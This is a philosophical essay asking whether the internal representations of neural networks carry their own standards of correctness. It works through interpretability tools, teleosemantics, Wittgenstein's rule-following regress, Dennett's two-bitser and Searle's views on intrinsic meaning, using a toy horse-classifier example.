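# Whether the Internal Representations of Neural Networks Have Intrinsic Norms of Use

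## What it means for an internal state to be correct or incorrect

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Engineers start with arbitrary settings for those steps and run a training procedure that adjusts them, example by example, until the outputs improve. Between input and output the program computes many intermediate numbers, which researchers in a field called mechanistic interpretability study to find out how the program works. They usually describe a pattern of these numbers as standing for something, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. This description assumes a standard of correctness, because a pattern that stands for something can presumably do so wrongly, and something has to settle what counts as wrong. Philosophers have long argued over where such standards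 come from in human and animal minds, and some now ask the same about networks.

Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals. Researchers find a pattern in its intermediate numbers that is strongly active for horses and close to inactive for nearly everything else, so they name it "horse". The pattern is then strongly active again for a photograph of a cow in a field at night. Most people would call that a mistake, but it is harder to say what makes it one. It may be a mistake only because it doesn't match the name the researchers chose. It could also be a mistake because of the training procedure, if training kept the pattern because it helped with horses, or because later steps of the program raise the score for "horse" whenever the pattern is active. Or there may be no mistake, because the pattern stands for "a horse, or a cow too dim to tell from one" and was accurate both times. Philosophers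 call the difficulty of ruling out such either-or readings the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with nearly the same case, a horse in poor light that sets off a "dog" state.

### Layers, activations and directions

The arithmetic runs in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. In an image network, early layers may respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects. An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input. Researchers speak of directions because a list of *d* numbers picks out a point in a space of *d* dimensions, just as two numbers pick out a point on a map. A direction is another list of *d* numbers, used as weights. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the strength with which the activation points along the direction.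 In symbols, the strength of direction φ for input *x* is φᵀh(*x*), where h(*x*) is the activation.

Real layers have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but an invented layer with three is enough to show the idea. Its horse direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0).

| Photograph | Activation | Strength along the horse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Horse by day | (3, 4, 1) | 5 |
| Cow by day | (4, −3, 2) | 0 |
| Dog by day | (−4, 3, 1) | 0 |
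| Cow at night | (2, 3.5, −1) | 4 |

Neither number alone would pick out horses. The first is highest for the cow by day, and the second is nearly as high for the dog as for the horse. The weighted sum separates the horse from the other two daylight animals, but it is also high for the cow at night.

Single numbers in real networks are often just as hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that individual neurons, which each supply one number, often respond to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a layer encodes more properties than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to one another. The survey describes this hypothesis as unproven for large language models. It also describes the more basic idea that a property corresponds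 to a straight direction as an approximation with known exceptions.

Researchers use several tools to find and test directions, and the standard of error differs between tools. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that a probe is a separate classifier that takes activations as input and makes a prediction. People supply the right answers by labeling the photographs, then train the probe on the activations. They count the probe as wrong about the night-time cow because they labeled that picture "cow".

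A sparse autoencoder needs no such labels. It is a second network that researchers train to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ z₁φ₁ + z₂φ₂ + …, with most of the z's at zero. The training penalty is the squared gap between the activation and its reconstruction, plus a constant times the total size of the z's. This penalty doesn't depend on whether the input contains a horse, so if the activation for the night-time cow lies along the horse direction, an autoencoder that assigns it a high value there has done what its training rewards. People or automated tools name the direction "horse" later, by looking through the inputs that activate it most strongly and inferring a concept from them.

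An intervention deliberately changes an internal state to see what changes downstream. For example, one could add the horse direction to the activation for an empty field and check whether the score for "horse" goes up. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a similar experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Researchers forced a direction associated with the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its normal maximum, and the model's answer to a question about its physical form became "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". The result shows that the direction affects the output, which a probe's success alone would not show.

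### Vehicle and content

Researchers call what they find with these tools "features", but the word is ambiguous. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that it sometimes means a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* finds well-known papers that use the word in both senses. People who agree that a feature is something internal may still disagree about what it is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and components of circuits among the candidates. Below, "feature" means a property that researchers take a network to represent, and directions are called "directions".

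Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the physical or numerical state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. In the example, the vehicle is the activation's strength of 4 along the horse direction, and the content, if there is one, is that a horse is in the picture.

A vehicle taken alone, such as the number four, is neither right nor wrong. It can be assessed only once it has a content, because a content brings with it a correctness condition, which states what must be the case for the representation to be accurate. For the content "there is a horse", the condition is that there is a horse in the photograph. A state misrepresents when its content does not fit the facts on that occasion. So most of the puzzle about the night-time cow is about how the vehicle gets its content, and better measurements of the vehicle will not solve it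 unless they bear on that question.

Here, "representation" means an internal state that stands for something and can do so accurately or inaccurately. Engineers often apply the word to any intermediate activation, and in that thin sense no representation could be mistaken. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding argues that many explanations of network behaviour rely on a fuller sense. Her example is a language model that wrongly classes "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher proposes that the model has taken "waltzes" for a verb. This proposal may be false, but it makes sense only if some state inside the model can represent a part of speech and can represent it incorrectly. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares how several disciplines use the concept, advises computer scientists to keep the word's various senses and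 say which one they mean.

That definition builds the possibility of error into representation itself, as most philosophers do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which adapts Harding's criteria, puts this as a slogan, "To be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent." Information, in one strict philosophical sense, cannot be false, because a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Smoke from a stage machine therefore carries no false information about a fire, and a person who runs for the exit has made the error themselves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) dissents from the majority view by leaving misrepresentation off its list of criteria, on the ground that a test for whether a state is a representation does not need it. This disagreement is about how to identify representations,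 and it still allows for inaccurate ones.

### Correct occurrence and correct use

When the horse direction is active, whether its occurrence is correct depends on whether the picture contains a horse. Correct use is a separate matter, and depends on whether the consumer, the later process that takes the state as input and acts on it, treats the state as a horse signal should be treated. In an animal classifier, this would mean, roughly, raising the score for "horse".

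Either the occurrence of a state or its use can be wrong without the other being wrong. With the cow at night, the direction is active, and the later layers raise the score for "horse". If the direction stands for horses, the occurrence is wrong but the use is right, because the later layers responded as they should to that signal. With a horse standing in front of a barn by day, the occurrence would be right but the use wrong if some quirk in a later layer turned the active horse direction into a higher score for "barn". A researcher who looked only at the final answers would see two errors and could not tell that they have different sources.

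Suppose, as a third case, that the later layers always discount the horse direction in dark pictures, and the network classifies the night-time cow correctly. One could say that the direction was wrong and the later layers corrected for it. But one could also doubt that the direction ever meant "horse" in dark pictures, since nothing downstream responds to it that way.

Harding's account of error divides a network into an upstream part that produces an activation and a downstream part that uses it. The activation misrepresents the input if its usual interaction with the downstream part would lead that part to process the input as though it had a property it lacks. Since usual use helps determine when an activation is wrong, the account requires some fact about which uses are usual. A use on a particular occasion can then depart from them.

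### Correctness conditions, functions and oughts

Calling the night-time activation "wrong" can mean at least three things. The weakest is that it fails a correctness condition, which only classifies the activation as accurate if a horse is present and inaccurate if not. Failing the condition does not imply that anyone is to blame or that anything has broken.

A functional norm is a standard that comes from what a part is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of the pineal gland, whose function is to secrete melatonin. A damaged gland that can no longer do so still has that function, which is why it counts as malfunctioning rather than as a different sort of organ. The theories in the entry, known collectively as teleosemantics, derive correctness conditions from such functions. But inaccuracy differs from malfunction.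 If every photograph in the training set showed an animal in daylight, the horse direction might be active for a cow even though every layer is working just as it did in training. Harding notes that theories disagree about such cases, where the surroundings rather than the mechanism are at fault, and that some versions of teleosemantics would usually deny that they are misrepresentations.

A prescriptive norm concerns what an agent ought to do or think. It would be odd to apply one to a layer of a neural network, and defenders of teleosemantics do not want to. They hold that functional norms are descriptive facts about what a part is for, and that no "ought" follows from them without a further premise. Philosophers of language dispute whether a correctness condition already implies an ought, with little consensus according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning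 and Content*.

### What "intrinsic" can mean

Whichever standard applies, it might belong to the network or come from outside it. People often describe this as the question of whether the standard is intrinsic, but that word has several meanings that are easy to confuse. Van Moer, writing on the dispute between the philosophers Daniel Dennett and John Searle, complains that colleagues often confuse intrinsic meaning with original meaning.

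 The confusion is easy to fall into, because a standard can be free of one kind of outside dependence and full of another.

In the most demanding sense, an intrinsic standard depends on nothing outside the state itself. If someone copied the three numbers for the night-time cow, (2, 3.5, −1), into a spreadsheet of temperature readings, the same standard would still apply to them, and the spreadsheet would contain a false claim about a horse. Hardly anyone believes this, and few believe the counterpart for brains. Defenders of teleosemantics tend to accept that two people who are physically identical from the skin inward could differ in what their thoughts refer to, because their histories or surroundings differ. An argument that networks lack such standards would therefore not show that they differ from brains.

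A standard can also be intrinsic in the much weaker sense that it does not depend on an interpreter, so it would hold even if nobody took the state to mean anything. The pineal gland had its function before there were anatomists, although that function depends on a long history outside any one gland. According to Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, teleosemantics implies that an organism's history affects the content of its present thoughts. History is not an interpreter, so thoughts have a similar status on this theory. The animal classifier's history does involve people, since engineers picked the photographs and the labels. The question is whether their choices merely helped to bring the standard about, or whether the standard consists in somebody's interpretation of the state.

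The remaining sense concerns whether meaning is borrowed. The word "horse" on a stable door has derived meaning, which comes from the intentions and conventions of English speakers, while original meaning is not borrowed from anyone. Dennett has argued against the idea of original meaning, even for human thoughts, and *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his arguments fail. Whether a standard is borrowed and whether it depends on an interpreter are separate questions, though they often have the same answer. For example, engineers might train a second classifier to copy the first one's activations. If the first classifier's horse direction had a standard that no interpreter supplied, the copy's standard might be borrowed from it and still not depend on anyone's interpretation.

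The main question about networks is whether their internal states have a standard of correctness that does not depend on an interpreter. Here, "intrinsic norm" means a standard of this kind. Philosophers disagree about whether correctness requires such independence. Beckmann and Queloz report that some require only that third parties can assess a state as correct or incorrect, while others look to the state's function.

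For a network's internal representations to have intrinsic norms of use, facts about the network, its training, its surroundings or how its later layers use the state must determine that a direction means "horse" rather than "horse or dim cow". Activating for a dim cow at night would then be an error whether or not anyone had named the direction. Those facts must also leave room for error. If the direction stands for everything that activates it, any rule for its use is impossible to break.

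The answer would be no if the facts about the network fitted both readings equally well, and the choice between them depended only on a researcher's label or purpose. A probe's high accuracy would not change this, because people supply the labels that define accuracy. The answer could also be mixed. Van Moer points out that a state's meaning may be partly intrinsic and partly relative to an observer. A network might fit that description if its workings ruled out "tractor" and "daylight cow" as contents of the horse direction, but an interpreter still had to decide whether the cow at night was a mistake.

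## Whether meaning must come from an interpreter

If a researcher's reading decides whether the night-time cow was a mistake, the standard is the researcher's and the network has none of its own. Many people find it natural to think that all signs work this way, since a mark on paper seems to mean nothing until somebody takes it to mean something. This view leads to a regress. The researcher's thoughts depend on brain states, which presumably also mean something. If those states need an interpreter, so does whatever that interpreter thinks with, and so on without end, which would leave nothing with any meaning. The argument applies to people as much as to networks, so anyone who believes that people mean things has to reject some step in it.

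### How the regress works

The best-known version comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a book of short numbered remarks, many of them exchanges with an imagined opponent. Wittgenstein never sets the argument out in order, but sections 198 to 201 suggest these steps:

1. A sign has a correct use only under some interpretation.
2. An interpretation is another sign.
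3. So the interpretation has a correct use only under a further interpretation, which is also a sign, and so on without end.
4. So no sign fixes its own correct use, whether it is in a book, a head or a machine.

Walkers could take an arrow on a signpost to point towards its tip or towards its tail, and the painted shape alone doesn't rule out either reading. The same would be true of a sign in someone's head. Hopkins's *Rules, Privacy, and Physicalism* discusses Wittgenstein's example of a person who pictures a cube on hearing the word "cube". The picture doesn't force them to use the word in a particular way, because they could also take it as a picture of boxes in general.

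The second step depends on what an interpretation is. Wittgenstein proposes using the word only for replacing one expression of a rule with another. If a walker writes "go towards the tip" under the arrow, that is an interpretation in his sense, and a stranger could misunderstand it just as they could the arrow. In section 198 he remarks that any interpretation "hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

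In section 201, Wittgenstein argues that if any action can be interpreted as fitting a rule, it can also be interpreted as breaking it, and then nothing counts as fitting or breaking the rule. Saul Kripke's sceptical argument about meaning starts from this remark. The same problem would arise for the horse direction. Its activation for the night-time cow is wrong if the direction is interpreted as "horse", but right if it is interpreted as "horse, or cow too dim to tell from one". Engineers could train a second network to print a caption for the direction, but the caption "horse" would be another sign open to the same doubt.

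### The diary

Wittgenstein argues in section 258 that the owner of an inner sign can't fix its use just by deciding what it will stand for. He imagines a person who wants to keep track of a recurring sensation, so they concentrate on it and write "S" in a calendar on every day that they have it. They can't define "S" in words that anyone else would understand, so only their concentration could give it a meaning. The next time they write "S", they have no way to tell whether the sensation is the same one or only seems to be. Whatever seems right to them is right, so Wittgenstein concludes that we can't talk about "right" here.

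The diarist might try to check the new sensation against a memory of the old one. In section 265, Wittgenstein compares this to checking a train time by remembering the timetable. The remembered timetable can confirm the time only if the memory is correct, and there is no independent check on the memory. He also compares relying on such a memory to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure a story is true.

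Unlike the diary, a network is open to inspection. Anyone with the file can compare its activations with the photographs, so the diary case doesn't show that a network's states lack a standard of correctness. It does show that the horse direction can't be correct merely because it was active, and that a second state can't confirm it if that state is just a function of the first. If a later layer computed a "horse confirmed" signal from the horse direction alone, the signal would also come on for the night-time cow, so it would provide no independent check.

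Wittgenstein also describes what would change if "S" had a use. Suppose the diarist discovers that a pressure gauge shows a rise in blood pressure whenever they have the sensation. They can now report the rise without the gauge. It no longer matters whether they recognise the sensation correctly, and Wittgenstein compares the supposed mistake to a knob that isn't connected to the machine. But an entry could still be wrong if they wrote "S" when their blood pressure hadn't risen. Its use gives the entry a standard of correctness that other people can check by measuring the diarist's blood pressure.

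### Readers inside the system

The regress is especially awkward for theories that explain thinking by symbols in the brain. Wittgenstein once held such a theory. In *Wittgenstein and the Life of Signs*, Hopkins quotes a letter in which the young Wittgenstein tells Bertrand Russell that thoughts consist of "psychical constituents" related to reality in the way words are. He left it to psychology to find out what those constituents were and how they were related to things. He later complained that the theory leaves out what makes an element of thought stand for one thing and not another, which he considered the main point.

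A theory that explains understanding by inner symbols can't explain what those symbols mean by saying that some part of the mind reads them. Reading takes understanding, so the reader would need inner symbols of its own, and another reader to read them. A letter in The New York Review of Books calls this the homunculus fallacy, after the "little man" whom such explanations tacitly put inside the head. People who describe neural networks can commit it too. If saying that later layers "interpret" the horse direction meant that those layers first work out what the direction is about, they would already need a representation of horses.

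The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker think the mistake comes earlier, with the idea that there are symbols in the brain at all. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* they accuse neuroscientists of a "mereological fallacy", the mistake of ascribing to part of a creature what makes sense only of the whole. Their examples include the claims that the brain contains symbols and that it represents information. They argue that a symbol has a meaning because there is a convention for using it, and that a convention needs users, such as people, who can follow it, break it and correct one another. Patches of cortex can't do these things, so nothing in the cortex is a symbol for the brain.

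According to *Do Brains Think?*, Bennett and Hacker say much the same about computers. They deny that a computer manipulates symbols by following rules, and describe it as an artefact that produces the same results as correct, rule-governed manipulation would. On this view, the later layers of the animal classifier don't use the horse direction as a sign of anything. If the activation for the night-time cow is an error, it is an error by the standards of the people who built or study the classifier.

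This is a fair warning against treating a layer as a small person, but it is weaker as a general argument against inner representation. *The Nonsense View*, a chapter on their criticism, argues that it fails by their own standards and reports that neuroscientists who know of it don't endorse it. Words need conventions because only agreement connects the sound "horse" with horses, but other things that can be accurate or inaccurate may not need them. Defenders of teleosemantics, who derive correctness conditions from what a state is for, never claimed that such a state works like a word, so showing that brains have no conventions doesn't refute them.

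Bennett and Hacker (2024), in *The Representational Fallacy in Neuroscience and Psychology*, add an objection that fits networks even less well. A painting has a medium, such as oil, which is distinct from what the painting depicts. They say mental images have a message but no medium, so calling them representations is confused. Even if they are right about mental images, a network's activations plainly have a medium, because they are numbers that anyone can print out.

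### Code that a machine executes

Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that people think in an inner code, so he had to explain why the code doesn't need a reader. He based his answer on how computers run programs. Programmers write in a language convenient for people, and another program translates their instructions into machine code, the basic code of that type of machine. Nothing translates the machine code further. Engineers have built the circuits so that each instruction causes the operation it stands for, and the machine can execute the code without understanding it. Fodor proposed that the brain's basic code works the same way, so that understanding English might require translation into the code but the code requires no further translation.

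A neural network also works without a reader. Suppose the next layer of the animal classifier raises the score for "horse" by twice the strength along the horse direction. The daylight horse, with a strength of 5, adds 10 to the score, and the night-time cow, with a strength of 4, adds 8. No part of the network looks up what the direction means before multiplying, so there is no regress of readers.

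But the multiplication would be exactly the same if the direction stood for "horse or dim cow". Fodor's answer explains how a system can act on a code without interpreting it, but not what the code is about. Wittgenstein had raised this difficulty in the 1930s with the pianola, a piano that plays itself from a roll of punched paper. One might say that the meaning of the holes is their effect on the keys. But in a pianola in bad condition the holes produce hisses and bangs, so their meaning would have to be their effect on a pianola in good condition. Raleigh argues in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms* that this assumes what it was meant to explain, because to say which condition is good, one must already know how the machine is supposed to respond to the holes.

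Fodor came to accept that he also had to explain how inner representations relate to the world, which Hopkins quotes him calling the problem that representational theories have always had to solve. Raleigh notes that Fodor later added a separate causal theory of how the basic symbols refer to things. A defender of intrinsic norms in networks can therefore use Fodor's reply to remove the inner reader, but will need another account to decide whether a representation means "horse" or "horse or dim cow".

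### Dividing the reader into simpler parts

Daniel Dennett accepts the inner reader as a first step and then breaks it down into simpler readers. Suppose a theorist explains how someone recognises horses by saying that a reader in the brain looks at the image and reports what is there. That explains nothing if the reader is as clever as the person. But the theorist can replace it with several readers that each do something easier, such as detecting legs or judging size, and then replace each of those with still simpler ones. The simplest readers only compare two brightness levels and answer yes or no, which a simple device can do. The regress ends because each reader needs less intelligence than the one it helps to explain.

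In *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"*, Dennett credits Alan Turing with the idea that a perfect computing machine need not know what arithmetic is. A neural network is an unusually good example, since every operation in it is simple arithmetic, and the network can sort photographs of animals although no single operation recognises anything.

Searle doesn't think that decomposing a task gets rid of the homunculus. He argues that decomposition explains how a complicated task reduces to simple ones, but that even a simple device outputs 1 or 0 only in the sense that someone treats its voltages as 1s and 0s. His argument depends on the controversial view that even symbols and their grammar exist only relative to an observer.

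A less controversial problem is that the division into committees doesn't determine what the reports at the top are about, even if nobody has to read the symbols at the bottom. One theorist could describe the top committee of the animal classifier as looking for horses, and describe each member's job to match. Another could describe the same arithmetic as a search for horses and dim cows. Anyone who wants a fact about which description is right would have to find it in something other than the division into committees. This would not trouble Dennett, who doubts that there is always such a fact.

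### Following a rule without interpreting it

Wittgenstein himself rejects the first step of the regress. He says in section 201 of *Philosophical Investigations* that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, and that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People show this grasp in what they call obeying a rule and going against it in actual cases. A walker who has learned to use signposts sees the arrow and turns left without first choosing an interpretation of it. According to *The Paradox in PU § 201*, Wittgenstein is rejecting the idea that an act of interpretation must always come between an expression and its meaningful use.

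But if the walker doesn't interpret the arrow, something else has to make turning left correct. In section 198 Wittgenstein first suggests that the walker has been trained to react to the sign in a particular way and now does so. His opponent objects that this gives only a causal connection, which explains how people came to go by signposts but not what going by a signpost consists in. Wittgenstein replies that he has also said that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom. A trained network has the causal connection. Whether it could have anything like a custom depends on what a custom requires, and in particular on whether it requires a community.

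On Hopkins's less demanding reading, people understand their own concepts correctly if others could interpret them as doing so, based on regularities in what they say and do. This is compatible with an intrinsic norm as defined earlier, because the regularities exist whether or not anyone interprets them. But the regularities are necessary. In section 207, Wittgenstein imagines people who make speech-like sounds that have no regular connection with their actions, and he says that we wouldn't call this a language. Raleigh further concludes that Wittgenstein was open to the idea that a machine could think, provided its behaviour showed a rich enough pattern of such regularities.

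Hopkins also thinks that interpreting oneself differs from interpreting someone else. An observer who says that a person is adding two has a hypothesis, which further observation can support or undermine. When the person says it of themselves, the statement is part of the same practice and can't justify it. Similarly, if a language model were asked what one of its own directions stands for, its answer would be another output of the system under investigation, and researchers would have to test it like any other hypothesis.

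The reading is incomplete as a theory of content. The regularities in the animal classifier rule out "tractor", but "horse" and "horse or dim cow" may fit all of them equally well, and the mere possibility of interpretation doesn't favour either. Lane, in *Resolution in §201 of the Philosophical Investigations*, would say that expecting a theory from Wittgenstein here is a mistake, since section 201 undermines itself if read as opposing a definite view of rules. If Lane is right, the remark may still free people from the regress, but it can't establish which facts about a network would make its states correct.

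### Original and derived meaning

Another response is that the chain of interpreters ends in minds, whose thoughts have meaning without getting it from an interpreter. The philosopher John Haugeland called such meaning original, and Searle usually calls it intrinsic. An encyclopedia has only derived meaning, and putting it into a computer that answers questions doesn't seem to change this. On this view, giving a computer a goal of its own doesn't change it either. A chess program has states that are about positions on the board, but its makers gave it the aim of winning.

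Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, holds that minds have intrinsic content whereas programs consist only of formal operations, so running a program is never enough for having a mind. The letter in The New York Review of Books draws a related contrast between commercial computers, which can be described as computing because people design and buy them for that, and the brain, which has no outside user. If this is correct, the horse direction can misrepresent only as a map can, relative to people's purposes. Its activation on a cow at night is an error because people wanted a horse detector, and without people it would be neither right nor wrong.

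The position does not explain how a brain state could mean "horse" without an interpreter if an activation cannot. Searle's answer is that intrinsic meaning is a biological phenomenon that depends on the brain's specific biochemistry. Raleigh sees this as the temptation Wittgenstein described, to suppose that thought needs a special organic medium because no ordinary mechanism could do what thought does. Neurochemistry may turn out to matter, but saying that it does would not explain how any chemical could be about horses.

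### The two-bitser

Dennett denies that there is any original meaning, in people or in machines. His example is the two-bitser, a vending machine device built in the United States to accept quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the device goes into a physical state that Dennett calls Q. It sometimes also goes into Q when someone inserts a slug, a worthless disc that resembles a quarter closely enough. The laws of physics explain both responses equally well. The response to the slug counts as a mistake only because the device's designers, owners and users intend it to detect quarters, not quarters or slugs.

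Now someone ships the machine to Panama. Dennett reports that American mints made Panama's quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as American quarters, so ordinary vending machines can't tell the two coins apart. The machine's wiring hasn't changed, and it still goes into the same physical state for either coin. But in Panama that state is the correct response to a quarter-balboa and an error in response to an American quarter, which now counts as a slug.

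Dennett then asks what the machine's response to its first quarter-balboa means. His answer depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, its first response is already a correct detection of one. If it arrived by accident, the first response means nothing, though later ones may mean something once the people in charge notice that the machine is useful. A counter still showing ten years of American coins would make no difference. Examining the machine's insides wouldn't settle the question either, because a machine made to order for Panama could be exactly like it.

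Most of Dennett's opponents accept this, since they think the states of a vending machine have only borrowed meaning, but they object when he says the same about people. He imagines that Jones looks out of a window and thinks he sees a horse. Someone then takes Jones to a planet where the animals that look like horses are a different species, "schmorses". Dennett's opponents hold that when Jones sees one, he either wrongly believes it is a horse or rightly believes it is a schmorse, and that there is a fact about which he believes (or perhaps he is too confused to believe either). Dennett sees no reason to expect a deeper fact about Jones than about the two-bitser.

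To support this, he describes a robot built to protect someone's hibernating body until the year 2401. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger by itself for centuries, and it may form alliances with other robots or even abandon its mission. Opponents must say that its states have only the meaning they derive from the robot's job. Richard Dawkins's account of evolution also describes human beings as machines, which natural selection has shaped to preserve their genes. If the robot's meaning is derived because it came from a design process, human meaning is derived too.

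The argument has a gap. The robot's builder has intentions and can lend them, but natural selection, as Dennett himself insists, represents nothing, so it has no meaning to lend. If "derived" means lent by someone else's intentions or conventions, then meaning that comes from natural selection isn't derived, and one could call it original. Dennett's case for indeterminacy survives this objection better. He holds that when the evidence about a thing's function supports two interpretations equally, there is no further fact to discover, and that claim doesn't depend on anything about the source of the meaning.

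Suppose a ranger wants to count large animals in a field after dark, and buys the animal classifier because its horse direction responds to cows at night. The ranger uses it without retraining it. By Dennett's reasoning about the Pepsi franchise, the activation for a cow at night is then correct from the first evening. If the classifier had ended up on the ranger's computer by accident, the same activation would at first have no such meaning. On this view, the network's internals don't determine when the activation is correct, and sometimes its surroundings and history may not either. Fred Dretske replied that an artefact could acquire original meaning by learning, although it couldn't have any when it was created. The two-bitser example can't test this reply because the two-bitser doesn't learn.

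### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, holds that theorists supply the content of representations, at least in computational explanations. For Egan, a computational theory specifies which mathematical function a mechanism computes and how its states carry out the computation. Her favourite example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which cells smooth the pattern of light on the retina and find the places where brightness changes most sharply. The mechanism would compute the same function if it were part of an animal's hearing. When theorists say that the cells' output represents the edges of objects, they add what Egan calls an intentional gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain, in this case seeing.

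A gloss such as "edge" has to suit both the animal's normal surroundings and the theorist's question, so it isn't arbitrary. But Egan doesn't think that any natural relation between the cells and edges makes it the only correct gloss. She does allow that the states have mathematical content, because the theory identifies them by the function they compute.

The computational description of the network's response to the night-time cow consists of the sum 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3.5 + 0 × (−1) = 4 and what later layers do with the result. By this description, the response is correct because 4 is the right answer to the sum, while a hardware fault that produced 7 would be an error. The response becomes an error when a researcher who wants to explain how the network sorts animals glosses the direction as "horse". Another researcher, who wanted to know what the network can detect in the dark, could gloss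 it as "large animal" and count the same activation as accurate, and neither researcher would be mistaken about the network.

Carvalho and Figueiredo (2020) reach a similar conclusion about brains from how neuroscientists find representations. They argue that recordings of neurons are meaningless until researchers use the known times of each stimulus to pick out patterns that go with it. On their view, the patterns then represent the stimulus for the researcher who has learned to read them, and the neural activity itself has no content. This describes probing a network fairly well, since people also choose the labels for a probe and look for matching patterns. It fits interventions less well. When researchers strengthened the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers changed because of what later layers did with the direction, and those layers would have done the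 same without an observer. Carvalho and Figueiredo require a representation to have a user, but they assume that the user is someone with cognitive capacities. A defender of intrinsic norms can ask why a later process in the network could not be the user.

The gloss view also cannot explain all content. "Horse" works as a gloss only because the researcher who writes it means something by it. If the researcher's meaning were in turn a gloss that another theorist put on the researcher's brain, that theorist's meaning would need the same explanation, and so on without end. The contents of network states can therefore be glosses only if some thoughts have their content in another way.

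## Symbols and rules in formal systems

The rules of arithmetic and logic are obvious candidates for standards that need no interpreter. A student can check whether each line of a calculation follows from the last without knowing what the calculation is about. Neural networks also turn numbers into other numbers by fixed steps. If rules alone could give symbols a correct use, the arithmetic a network performs might give its internal states one too.

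### Rules without meanings

A formal system has a stock of symbols, formation rules that determine which strings of symbols count as formulas, and derivation rules that determine which formulas one may write down given others. In a small example, the symbols are the letters p, q and r, brackets and the sign #. Each letter is a formula, and if A and B are formulas, so is (A # B). There are three derivation rules:

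1. From A and B together, derive (A # B).
2. From (A # B), derive A.
3. From (A # B), derive B.

Someone who starts with (p # q) can derive q by rule 3, p by rule 2 and then (q # p) by rule 1. They don't need to know what the symbols stand for, and neither does a referee who objects when they derive (p # q) from p alone. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, treats it as essential to computation that a machine or a person can carry out the procedure without knowing what the symbols mean.

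In this sense, the symbols have a norm of use without any interpretation. But the norm covers only moves from one formula to another, not whether p should have been written down in the first place. A rule of this kind could make a later layer's use of the horse direction incorrect, but it couldn't make the direction's activation for the night-time cow inaccurate.

The norm also belongs to an abstract system that somebody defined, and it applies to marks on paper only if something connects them to that system. A child who copies "(p # q)" under "p" as a decoration hasn't broken a rule. For an adult, the connection could be an intention to work in the system, or training in a practice of doing so. Searle, like Bennett and Hacker, thinks machines have no counterpart to this. He contrasts them with a person who consciously works through a long division and writes what they do because they are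 following the rules.

### Moves that preserve truth

The sign # behaves like "and". If p stands for "the horse is brown", q for "the horse is asleep" and # for "and", all three rules lead from true statements only to true statements. Haugeland used this idea to explain how a mechanical device could reason. The machine responds only to the shapes or voltages of its symbols, but its designers choose its moves so that true statements lead to true statements under the intended interpretation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), the philosopher David Chalmers quotes Haugeland's motto, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself", where syntax is the form of the symbols and semantics is their meaning.

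The motto explains how steps that ignore meaning can produce sensible results, but it doesn't settle what the symbols mean. The letters could stand for any statements. Even # could also mean "or", in which case the same three rules lead from false statements only to false statements, because "p or q" is false exactly when p and q are both false. The rules don't indicate whether someone who derives a formula should accept or reject it.

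Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, collects less artificial cases. In one, which Fodor took from the philosopher Georges Rey, a computer simulating the Six Day War and another simulating a game of chess go through identical internal steps. The same state might put a bishop on the wrong square under the chess reading and a tank in its correct historical position under the war reading.

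Rapaport also uses a case from Michael Rescorla, in which a short program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The program replaces the pair with the second number and the remainder from dividing the first by it, and repeats this until the remainder is zero. Given the numerals 115 and 20, it produces 5, which is right in base 10. In base 13, the same numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. A machine that handled the numerals in the same way would therefore give a wrong answer to people who count in base 13.

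### One device, two logic gates

The same ambiguity affects the simplest parts of a computer. Suppose a device has two input wires and one output wire, each at a low or high voltage. The output is high only when both inputs are high. Engineers could read a high voltage as 1 and a low one as 0, or the other way round.

| Input voltages | Output voltage | Reading high as 1 | Reading high as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
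| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high is read as 1, the device computes AND, which gives 1 only if both inputs are 1. If high is read as 0, it computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. Schweizer uses the same swap to argue that there is no independent fact about what the two symbols represent.

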